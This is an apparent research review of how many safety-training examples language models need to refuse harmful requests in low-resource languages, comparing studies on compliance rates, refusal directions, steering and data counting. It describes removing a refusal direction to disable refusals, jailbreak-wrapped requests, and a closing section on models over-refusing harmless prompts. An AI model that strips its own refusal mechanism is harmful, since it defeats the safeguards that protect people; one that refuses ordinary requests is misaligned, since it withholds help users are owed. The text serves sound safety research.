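The starting model matters too, though how much may depend on the safety examples. The RefusEU models had lost their refusals, and training may have restored behaviour that the original developer had already extended to many languages. If so, English examples would look more effective than they would in a model that had never learned to refuse. Yet when Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus-8B with SFT, its average harmful compliance outside English was 3.3% starting from the pretrained version, which had no instruction tuning, and 3.0% starting from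 the instruction-tuned version. Earlier safety training hardly affected the result with so many refusals in so many languages, but it could still matter a great deal with a few hundred English ones.

Of the three studies, only the RefusEU study trained models of two sizes from the same family. After English-only training, the 70B model complied with harmful requests in lower-resource languages more often than the 8B model did, but size was not the only difference between them. Before any DPO, the 8B model answered about a quarter of Slovak prompts in another language, which the 70B model almost never did. The researchers also used twice as many machines for the 70B model with the same batch settings, which would normally mean half as many updates per epoch. Gemma and Qwen, which are close in size, responded very differently to English examples. Developers have no good reason yet to assume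 that larger models need more examples in each language.

None of these comparisons measures the effect of one more example, because each adds or removes a language's whole set. On the exponential curve, that effect depends on the example's language and on how many examples the training already includes. Suppose harmful compliance in Slovenian starts at 60% and has a floor of 2%, with k = 200 and a weight of 0.1 for English examples. After 2,889 English examples, the rate is 15.7%. Another 100 English examples would lower it by 0.7 points, and 100 Slovenian ones by 5.4. If the training already included 2,889 Slovenian examples, neither addition would have any visible effect.

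To measure the weight for one pair of languages, researchers would have to vary the number of examples in both languages while keeping the number of training updates fixed. Combining 0, 100 and 400 Slovenian examples with 0, 1,000 and 4,000 English ones would take nine runs and show roughly how many English examples can replace 100 Slovenian ones. Running each combination three times would bring the total to 27 runs. RefusEU's twelve languages form 66 pairs, so measuring them all this way would take nearly 1,800 runs.

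## Whether low-resource languages need more examples or stop at a higher floor

No published study seems to vary only the number of safety examples in a single low-resource language, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from checking whether a harmful request in Khmer or Yoruba produces the same activity inside a model as one in English. The rest comes from harmful-compliance rates measured after training on only one amount of safety data.

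Whether a few examples are enough depends largely on how many harmful requests the model already recognises in the language and whether it knows the language well enough to write a usable reply.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

The best evidence that a few examples could be enough comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten high-resource languages, seven medium-resource ones and six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The drop varied by model. In the low-resource languages, Gemma still refused 70.3%, while Llama refused 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%.

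To find out whether the models had recognised the requests they answered, the researchers built a harmfulness score using only the high-resource languages. Let h(x) be the model's activations at one layer when it reaches the end of prompt x. The researchers averaged these activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction v, and the score of any prompt is

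s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is higher the further the prompt's activations lie towards the harmful side. This direction matters to the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed it during generation, refusal of harmful requests in the high-resource languages dropped to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

They then scored prompts in the other languages with the same v. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time (an AUC above 0.85), and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. The AUC was often this high even in languages where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, so the model had information about the harm but still answered.

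But harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that harmful prompts in English score between 7 and 11 and harmless ones between 1 and 4, and that the model tends to refuse anything above 5.5. If harmful prompts in Khmer score between 4 and 7 and harmless ones between 1 and 3, the two ranges still don't overlap, but about half of the harmful Khmer prompts fall below 5.5 and get an answer. Lowering the cutoff to 3.5 for Khmer would catch all the harmful ones.

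The researchers tested the effect of this shift by adding increasing amounts of v to the activations. In Qwen, refusal in the low-resource languages recovered, but it needed a larger addition to peak than refusal in the high-resource languages did, as one would expect if the harmful prompts had started further below the cutoff.

They also built a classifier that resets the cutoff for each language:

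1. Score a few harmful and harmless prompts in the target language with the direction learned from high-resource languages.
2. Try different cutoffs and keep the one with the best F1, a measure that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.
3. Freeze that cutoff and apply it to new prompts in the language.

One or two prompts of each kind often improved the classifier, especially for Qwen and Llama, whose cutoffs from high-resource languages had fitted the low-resource languages badly. Keeping the old direction and moving the cutoff usually worked better than learning a new direction from the same few prompts. Using ten directions instead of one worked better still. With any number of target-language prompts, the ten-direction classifier also beat one that applied the same procedure to a random direction, so the prompts alone did not account for its performance.

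### From a classifier to refusals

The researchers used the classifier to control the model's refusals. The method adds v to the model's activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes v when it labels a prompt harmless. They measured refusal selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. The table gives the average selectivity over the six low-resource languages.

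| Model | Unmodified | Steered, high-resource data only | Steered, with 32 target-language prompts of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With 32 prompts of each kind, selectivity averaged 54.5 across the three models, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models. Two earlier steering methods did worse with the same data. CAST left selectivity almost unchanged at 33.6, and AdaSteer lowered it to 6.8, mostly by refusing harmless requests.

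Qwen and Gemma got at least about four-fifths of their improvement without any prompts in the target language, while Llama got worse until some were included. Even for this lightweight fix, the number of target-language prompts needed depended more on the model than on anything the six languages have in common.

The prompts had labels but no refusals, and they were used to adjust a classifier that the researchers had already fitted to about 4,000 prompts in high-resource languages. The model's weights stayed the same, so 32 is not a count of safety training examples. Fine-tuning has to produce the same change in behaviour by altering the weights, which may take many more examples, or fewer if earlier training has already made most of the necessary changes. The experiment does support the idea that a model can be missing very little in a low-resource language and still comply with most harmful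 requests.

A better cutoff still leaves many harmful requests unrefused. The steered models refused only 67.2% of them in the low-resource languages. In Gemma, 93.7% of the failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which a better classifier could fix. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model still did not refuse after the method added v. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Amharic requests rose from 4.4% to only 32.2%. Some of these failures may be nonsense responses, which this study's judge counted as non-refusal. Even so, Qwen seems to have a second problem in these languages that recognising more harmful requests would not solve.

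### When the signal is weak

*Refusal Direction Is Universal across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025), which covered 14 languages, earlier attributed unsafe answers in low-resource languages to the model's poor separation of harmful and harmless requests. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), Wang and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction learned from English almost completely disabled refusals in the other languages, and that directions learned from German, Chinese or Thai also worked. Since models refuse in much the same way across these languages, Wang and colleagues concluded that poor separation explained the remaining failures outside English.

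Of those 14 languages, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. Ivanova translated the same prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, reviewed the translations by hand, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after adding the English refusal direction. The last column gives the silhouette score, which compares how close a harmful or harmless prompt's activations are to those of its own group and to those of the other group. The score is near 0 when the two groups overlap and near 1 when each is tightly clustered and far from the other.

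| Language | Not refused (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

The model did worst in the languages where the two kinds of prompt overlapped most. Belarusian behaved much more like English than like the other two languages. It is closely related to Russian and Ukrainian, but Tajik shows that having a close relative isn't always enough. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, which has far more text on the web, but Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses the Arabic script, so the model may not have connected them.

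The English direction more than halved the rate in Bashkir and Tajik but left it above 40%. Directions learned from those two languages were weaker still. When Ivanova removed the Belarusian direction, the model complied with 93% of English requests. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in English to only 33%. Removing the Bashkir direction left it at 6%, about where it started, and did not raise compliance even in Bashkir. If the model hardly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, subtracting the average harmless prompt from the average harmful one gives little more than noise.

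This is the strongest argument that low-resource languages need more examples. If Bashkir prompts barely activate the part of the model that controls refusal, each Bashkir refusal may teach the model less than an English one would, and the model would have to learn both which Bashkir requests are harmful and how to respond to them. But this is an inference from steering experiments. Ivanova did not train on any safety examples, so the results don't show how quickly compliance would fall as examples are added.

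The rates may overstate the danger, because they count every reply that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of harmful requests, but Ivanova's separate measure of successful attacks was 16%. The difference could be larger in Tajik and Bashkir, which the model probably writes less well.

### How much separation is enough

*Low-Resource Safety Failures* calls the weak-signal explanation incomplete because its harmfulness score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones even in languages where the models rarely refused. The two findings can be reconciled because a silhouette score uses every dimension of the activations, and most of them are unrelated to harm. Suppose prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 100 dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 units on average along one of them. The silhouette score is then about 0.04,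 lower than in Bashkir, yet a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one along that dimension 99.8% of the time.

So a model can have a usable signal despite a low silhouette score, but an AUC of 0.85 isn't enough to show that the signal is good. If the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the cutoff is set so that the model refuses only 5% of harmless requests, the AUC determines what share of harmful requests get through.

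| AUC | Harmful requests above the cutoff (%) | Harmful requests below it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 5 |

AUCs of 0.85 and 0.99 are both far above chance, but a model that relied on this score alone would have a floor of about 57% in a language with the first and 5% in a language with the second. More examples would not close that gap if they only moved the cutoff. Real models can use more than one direction, which is why the ten-direction classifier did better, and fine-tuning can also strengthen the signal. The table shows only that a model's existing ability to recognise harm is a matter of degree.

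Yoruba appears in both studies and looks like one of the weaker cases. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests, more than in any of the other five low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful. Steering with 32 Yoruba prompts of each kind raised refusals to 87.2% of harmful requests and 48.6% of harmless ones. In Khmer, the same treatment raised refusals of harmful requests from 31.1% to 74.3% and of harmless ones from 7.0% to 15.6%. A few examples might be enough for Khmer in this model, while Yoruba seems to need examples that teach the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

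*Low-Resource Safety Failures* also found that training prompts in one low-resource language can help in another. It added prompts in one such language to the classifier's training and tested the classifier in the others. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.908 in the other languages and 0.912 in the language of the added prompts. For Llama, it was 0.628 in the other languages and 0.804 in the language of the added prompts. If safety examples behave the same way, a developer working with Gemma, but not one working with Llama, could write them in whichever low-resource language is cheapest.

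### A limit set in pretraining

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues that pretraining limits how much safety training can help in lower-resource languages. Fine-tuning in high-resource languages made the models safer, but fine-tuning in lower-resource ones brought little improvement. Those models are now several generations old. A small improvement at one amount of training data could also mean that harmful compliance was falling slowly and would have kept falling with more data.

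More recent results show how hard it is to tell a real limit from other causes. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own training method with SFT, DPO and several others on four models. The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote a safe reply to each prompt for SFT, and both a safe and an unsafe reply for DPO. The table gives failure rates in percent on MultiJail for two of the models and five of the ten test languages.

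| Language | In training? | Qwen3-8B, before | SFT | DPO | LLaMA-3-8B, before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.2 |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Thai | No | 9.5 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | No | 19.7 | 35.9 | 23.2 | 39.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Swahili | No | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |

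Neither kind of training moved Qwen's failure rate in Swahili from about 95%. The training data contained no Swahili, so this apparent floor doesn't show how many Swahili examples Qwen would need. Qin and colleagues also counted replies as failures if the judge marked them either unsafe or invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant.

They report the split between invalid and unsafe replies only for their own method, which lowered Qwen's Swahili rate to 63.8%. Invalid replies made up 57.1 points of that and unsafe ones only 6.7. Qwen had reasoned safely in English about the Swahili requests but then failed to write a usable answer in Swahili. Invalid replies probably also made up much of the 95% rate under SFT and DPO. If so, pretraining limited Qwen's ability to write Swahili, and a developer who translated thousands of refusals to lower the rate would be working on the wrong problem.

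In Javanese, SFT raised Qwen's failure rate from 19.68% to 35.87%, far more than chance would produce with 315 prompts. Qin and colleagues say that invalid replies were negligible except in Swahili for the Qwen models. If that also holds for the SFT version, training on refusals in four other languages made Qwen less safe in Javanese. On a second test, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, so the increase may be limited to certain kinds of request.

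The SFT run may also have damaged Qwen's weaker languages more generally. On MMMLU, a multilingual test where guessing would score about 25%, its Swahili score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Qin and colleagues found a more extreme effect in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where SFT raised the failure rate from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili and from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai. DPO on the same prompts lowered the failure rate slightly in both languages. A limit set in pretraining would probably appear under both training methods.

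LLaMA-3-8B's harmful compliance rate in Swahili stayed above 50% under SFT and DPO, but this was not a floor, since another training method lowered it much further. Qin and colleagues used the model as its own teacher. The teacher is given a harmful request in both the target language and English, reasons in English and answers in the target language. The student is given only the target-language version and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Two variants of this method, trained on prompts in the same four languages, brought the Swahili rate down to 6.0% and 4.1%. The model had evidently learned enough Swahili in pretraining to do much better than its results under SFT and DPO suggested.

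### The same replies under another judge

Most of an apparent floor can come from how researchers score replies. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as failures and found that Llama-3.1-8B failed on 49.5% of MultiJail's Bengali prompts and 37.8% of its Swahili ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model on the same set of prompts but counted only replies that their judge considered unsafe, which averaged 4.3% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

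They also tested a public version of the model trained with MPO, the method that had cut Zhao and colleagues' rates to 12.4% in Bengali and 10.8% in Swahili. This version complied with 5.1% of prompts in the three languages by the new measure, slightly more than before training. MPO may mostly have replaced irrelevant replies with proper refusals. That is an improvement for someone writing in Swahili, but it is not the same as refusing requests the model would otherwise have helped with.

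### Amharic, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu

Neuwinger and colleagues' training runs are the best test of whether harmful compliance levels off at a higher rate in low-resource languages, because the same training data covered 44 languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful compliance on the translated HarmBench requests before training and after both SFT and DPO. It includes Swahili and French for comparison.

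| Language | In training? | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 16.8 → 2.6 |
| French | Yes | 4.8 → 1.1 | 8.5 → 1.5 | 7.2 → 1.7 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

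Before training, Apertus gave unsafe answers more often in Amharic and Yoruba than in any of the other 57 languages. Afterwards, its unsafe rates in both were within 0.2 points of its rate in French. Low rates under this judge can mean that a model writes nonsense, but before training Apertus wrote Amharic well enough to give unsafe answers to almost a third of the requests. It also refused only 4.3% of harmless Amharic requests after training, so it had not just stopped answering. In Apertus, then, the two low-resource languages that had seemed most likely to level off at a higher rate did not do so.

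Apertus was trained on about 4,700 refusals per language, assuming an even split. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 rows from the same mixture, which works out at about 800 to 1,000 refusals per language. Llama's harmful compliance rates were a little higher in the African languages than in French, but they were higher still in Estonian (4.3%) and Finnish (4.1%) than in Amharic, Yoruba or Swahili. About 900 refusals in a low-resource language, along with many more in other languages, were therefore enough to bring Llama's rate to between 2% and 4%. It is unknown whether 100 would have done the same, or whether 4,700 would have brought Llama down to Apertus's level.

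Harmful compliance in Apertus fell much less in Hausa and Zulu, which had no safety examples of their own, than in the three African languages that did. Zulu is in the same Bantu family as Swahili, which had examples, but this didn't help much. Apertus complied with 9.7% of requests in Zulu and 1.4% in Swahili. A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because other held-out languages did far better, including Basque (1.7%), Welsh (1.3%) and Maltese (1.0%). It seems to matter more when the model is also weak in the language, since refusals in 44 other languages were enough for languages that Apertus presumably handled fairly well, but less so for Hausa and Zulu.

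The rates of 6.9% and 9.7% show where training in other languages stopped helping, but it would be premature to call them floors. The Yoruba result suggests how much further examples in the language itself might lower the rate. The Hausa figure also depends on the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a second set of requests that they had adapted to each culture, for instance by naming local groups or events, and on these Apertus's harmful compliance in Hausa fell from 17.0% to 0.0%. Each language had only about 160 such requests on average, but with that many, a true rate of 6.9% would almost never produce a zero.

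Olmo's harmful compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, while it fell in Apertus and Llama. Having fewer training examples can't explain the rise, since Olmo received about as many refusals in Yoruba and Swahili and ended at 2.6% and 1.0%. As suggested earlier, training may have improved Olmo's Amharic faster than it taught the model to refuse. Olmo's starting rates in Armenian (5.4%) and Georgian (6.3%) were also among its lowest. Like Amharic, those languages have their own scripts, which Olmo may hardly have seen because it had little multilingual pretraining.

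The figure could also rest on very few replies. Neuwinger and colleagues flag Olmo's average after training because at least one of the results behind it, probably for a single language, is based on fewer than 30 replies that the judge could score, but they don't say which. If it was the Amharic result, 23.1% could be as few as 3 unsafe replies out of 13. Olmo's rate of refusing harmless requests after training also suggests that the judge could score few Amharic replies. That rate averaged 19.8% across languages but was exactly 0.0% in Amharic, Armenian and Georgian, as one might expect if the model produced little in those languages that the judge could read as a refusal.

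Amharic has no single floor. Training on the same kind of data left harmful compliance in Amharic at 1.3% in one model and 23.1% in another. Similarly, the same SFT data left the rate in Javanese at 6.3% in LLaMA-3 and 35.9% in Qwen3. In the formula f = (1 − r) · c, the share of harmful requests a model recognises (r) and the share of its replies that are usable (c) both depend on the model and the language. Training can change both, so a rate measured after one run is at most a floor for that model and training method.

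Two further training runs on Olmo would show whether its harmful compliance rate in Amharic is limited by the number of safety examples or by its ability in the language. One would double the number of Amharic refusals, and the other would keep the refusals as they are and add ordinary Amharic text and instructions. If only the first lowered the rate, Olmo would need more Amharic safety examples than Apertus or Llama did. If only the second did, the limit would be Olmo's ability in Amharic, and there would be little point in translating more refusals.

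## What counts as one example

Doubling Olmo's roughly 900 Amharic refusals could mean writing 900 new requests or rewording the existing ones. Either way the count would be about 1,800, but the model would probably learn more from the new requests. Studies also differ in how they phrase their requests, whether they translate them, which training method they use and how many times the model sees each example, so 500 examples in one study can have a much larger or smaller effect than 500 in another.

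### Seeds and variants

Neuwinger and colleagues built the training set of the MSafeTemp dataset from 2,000 English seed prompts. For each seed and language, a language model produced three templates (a translation and two paraphrases) and filled the blanks in each five ways, giving up to 15 harmful variants. More paraphrases or fillings brought diminishing gains in the prompts' diversity and quality. This finding doesn't cover how well a model refuses after training on them.

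A second variant of a template can teach a model something that the first did not, because the choice of phrase can determine whether a model refuses. On average, five fillings of a blank contained almost five different phrases. Testing only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that drew an unsafe answer.

But variants of one seed share its scenario and much of its wording, so they aren't independent either. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If N seeds have m variants each, and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same seed, the whole set is worth about

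N · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

unrelated examples. If ρ is 0, every variant counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the seeds count. The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. It is a rough guide to training too, because each training step follows the average gradient of a batch of examples.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested Apertus-8B on translated HarmBench prompts, using roughly 170,000 variants of 200 seeds. Their confidence interval, 8.4% to 11.9%, is as wide as about 1,140 unrelated prompts would have given, which implies an estimate of about 0.17 for ρ.

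The correlation between training examples could be different. The Aya study had about 900 pairs per language, which came from 100 seeds. If the correlation were also 0.17, those pairs would be worth about 380 unrelated requests, and adding more variants of the same seeds could not raise that above about 590. If it were 0.5, the pairs would be worth only 180.

The Apertus run would lose less because it used only part of the dataset. Its 208,000 refusals come to about 2.4 per seed in each language. With a ρ of 0.17, the 4,700 refusals per language would be worth about 3,800.

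Translating a request or wrapping it in a jailbreak can also inflate the count. XSafety, the source of Qin and colleagues' training prompts, has 28,000 entries, but these are 2,800 requests, each in ten languages. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) starts from 2,949 requests and expands them with different styles of attack.

Researchers could measure the value of a variant directly by training on 900 examples made from 900, 300 or 100 seeds. No published study seems to have done this with refusals. The closest experiments concern general helpfulness. *ALMA* (2024) compared 50,000 prompts picked at random with 50,000 picked to cover more kinds of request, and the more varied set led to better results on every alignment benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave better answers after training on varied questions from Stack Exchange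 than on uniform how-to articles from wikiHow, although the two sites also differ in other ways.

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same amount of annotation, ranking more answers to each prompt generally improved models more than adding prompts. The extra variety was in the answers, so this doesn't show that rewording a prompt is as good as writing a new one.

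Refusals can vary too. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) built four training sets from the same harmful prompts. The first paired every prompt with the same sentence, the second with one of ten stock refusals, the third with refusals that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt, and the fourth with those refusals rewritten in ten styles, including witty and poetic. All four sets contain the same number of examples, but a model trained on the first has nothing more to learn about how to refuse once it has memorised the sentence. *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that a model can also learn to associate stock refusals with particular words in the prompts instead of with harmful intent.

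### Questions and instructions

The form of a request also affects how much a model learns from refusing it. To test this, Bianchi and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B on the original questions behind their safety instructions, and on an even mixture of questions and instructions.

Training on questions made replies less harmful, but training on instructions or the mixture reduced harm more. The underlying requests were the same, so a difference in topic can't explain this. The mixture had half as many instructions as the instruction set but produced similarly safe replies, so either that many instructions were already enough, or the questions helped once the model had also seen some instructions.

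The form of a request can also change the starting rate of harmful compliance. Without safety examples, the model usually replied safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write a justification for the same claim.

These results don't show how many questions equal one instruction, because Bianchi and colleagues measured average harmfulness, not compliance. In addition, four of their five sets of harmful test prompts consisted of instructions, which favoured the models trained on instructions. Still, if a researcher compared Korean questions with English instructions, a slower fall in harmful compliance in Korean might have nothing to do with the language.

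The effects of different forms of request can be hard to separate, as in Neuwinger and colleagues' data. Nearly all of their seeds are manipulative prompts, yet training also reduced compliance with HarmBench's direct requests. But the training data also included 20,724 harmful requests without the manipulative framing, and these had more weight in training (2.5%) than 56,258 requests in jailbreak wrappers (2.0%). These direct requests may account for much of the reduction, despite being fewer.

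Apertus-8B's harmful compliance on HarmBench requests placed inside jailbreak wrappers fell from 31.8% to 0.9% after SFT. In an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, adding 15 safety examples per language brought no improvement over ordinary training when the model was tested on jailbreak prompts. The Apertus study used far more refusals and included wrapped requests in training, so the number of examples is only one possible reason for the difference.

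### Translated and native examples

Suzuki and colleagues' annotators wrote their examples in Japanese, while Zhao and colleagues translated theirs with Google Translate. For RefusEU, a language model wrote the requests directly in each of the twelve languages, though *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* acknowledges that synthetic data may miss linguistic and cultural nuances. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on equal numbers of translated and native safety examples, so nobody knows how many translated examples would be as effective as 100 native ones.

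Translations vary in quality. Professional proofreaders checked XSafety's machine translations twice, and when a tenth of the data was later inspected, over 99% of it passed. Neuwinger and colleagues automated the process and asked native or fluent speakers to rate samples in 11 languages. The raters gave the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels. If the other 9% are harmless, about 420 of the 4,700 refusals per language train the model to refuse harmless requests.

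Even a perfect translation keeps the original's cultural references. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B refused five German versions of a request to rally people for a harassment campaign, but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used a local term of abuse. After training, it refused that version too. The training data included 39,168 refusals of culturally adapted requests, but no run left them out, so we can't tell whether they were necessary.

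The language of the reply may also matter, especially in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on versions of the STAR-1 safety data and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average percentage of safe replies on two sets of harmful requests.

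| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English prompts and reasoning | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Translating the prompts made a much bigger difference than translating the reasoning, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of the latter. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, which could easily be chance in an experiment with one small model and an automated judge.

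### Refusals and preference pairs

Neuwinger and colleagues' two training stages used the same seeds, so comparing them shows how much the method can change the result. The table gives average harmful compliance, in percent, across the languages in each test.

| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | HarmBench | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Apertus-8B | WildGuardMix | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
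| Olmo-3-7B | HarmBench | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | WildGuardMix | 15.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuardMix | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

DPO roughly halved the remaining harmful compliance in Apertus on HarmBench, lowered it by a third in Olmo and didn't lower it in Llama, where there was little left to reduce. Apertus's fall was only 1.6 points, but the two outside judges found falls of 2.9 and 4.0 points in a smaller sample of replies.

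To make the pairs, the researchers had the fine-tuned model answer each harmful training prompt three times. They kept a prompt only if the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, which they then paired. Most prompts produced no pair because the model never complied. The Apertus dataset had 5,088 pairs for harmful prompts, about 116 per language, and 53,184 for harmless ones.

Each pair gave the model a refusal to imitate and one of its own bad answers to avoid. Every pair came from a prompt that the model handled inconsistently, so none covered behavior it had already fully learned, whereas many of the 208,000 SFT refusals probably did.

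The 116 pairs only had to correct what SFT had missed, and the model trained on them for three epochs, compared with one for SFT. The loss also included a small SFT-style term that directly raised the probability of the refusal. We therefore can't conclude that 116 pairs are as effective as thousands of refusals. Further SFT on the same 5,088 refusals would show how much the unsafe answers add.

The benefit of preference pairs varies between studies. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO worked much better than SFT in Korean when they trained LLaMA with the same 100 prompts, but in the Aya study, adding DPO after SFT brought no improvement.

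The choice of unsafe replies may explain part of this variation. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to avoid unsafe replies collected with three sampling methods. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 75% of the time before training. They succeeded 36% and 41% of the time after training on replies from two of the methods, and 24% of the time after training on those from the method that found the most varied replies.

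### Repetition and dilution

Bianchi and colleagues trained their models on each safety example four times, so 500 examples gave 2,000 showings. RefusEU used each of its 2,889 pairs per language three times, giving 8,667 showings. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of training updates fixed and found that Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B did better on difficult reasoning tests when trained on fewer worked solutions, repeated more often.

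The result may not hold for refusals, which are much shorter and teach something different. Suzuki and colleagues did find that 16 copies of 762 Japanese examples reduced violations more than single copies of 1,464. But the model given the repeated set trained on about eight times as many examples, counting repeats, so the comparison did not control for training length.

Ordinary instructions can dilute safety examples, but this seems to matter less when there are very many safety examples. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Apertus-8B on their safety data with and without 1.85 million general instructions. Harmful compliance on HarmBench was 3.3% with the general instructions and 3.0% without them. The general instructions mainly affected other abilities, raising the score on an instruction-following test from 46.8 to 67.8. Dilution might have had a much larger effect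 on safety if there had been only 500 refusals.

### What a study has to report

To compare doses, researchers need to know the number of distinct seeds, the number of variants per seed, the languages, the epochs, the training method and the amount of general data. The table gives these for two of the runs above.

| | Bianchi and colleagues, 500 examples | Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
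| Distinct seeds | 500 | 2,000 |
| Refusals per seed in each language | 1 | About 2.4 on average |
| Languages | 1 | 44 |
| Epochs | 4 | 1 for SFT, 3 for DPO |
| Method | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
| General instructions | 20,000 | 1.85 million |

Apertus had about nine times as many examples in each language as LLaMA had in English if every refusal counts as one example, but at most four times as many if only distinct requests count. Apertus was also trained on those requests in 43 other languages.

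## Over-refusal as the number of examples grows

More safety examples can also make a model refuse requests that it should answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses, and it can be plotted against the number of safety examples, just as harmful compliance is. The harmful compliance curve isn't enough to judge whether the number of examples is right, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%.

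Llama-3.3-70B is a less extreme case. On the WildGuardMix prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues built from templates, it complied with 11.9% of harmful requests in English but only 1.2% in Dutch and 0.6% in Hungarian. It also refused 50.2% of harmless requests in Dutch and 46.8% in Hungarian, compared with 1.3% in English, so its low harmful compliance in Dutch is partly a result of over-refusal. In Yoruba it has the opposite problem, complying with 9.9% of harmful requests and refusing only 0.5% of harmless ones.

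### Six doses in English

Bianchi and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from an early version of XSTest, a test suite for this purpose. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, as in "Where can I shoot a photo?", and others ask about killing weeds or why black olives are weaker than men.

The more safety examples LLaMA 7B had seen, the more of these prompts it mishandled, usually by refusing. With 2,000 examples it mishandled just over half, though with only 50 prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Even so, over-refusal clearly followed a different pattern from harm. The researchers judged 500 to 1,000 examples enough to reduce harm substantially, but over-refusal was still rising at 2,000.

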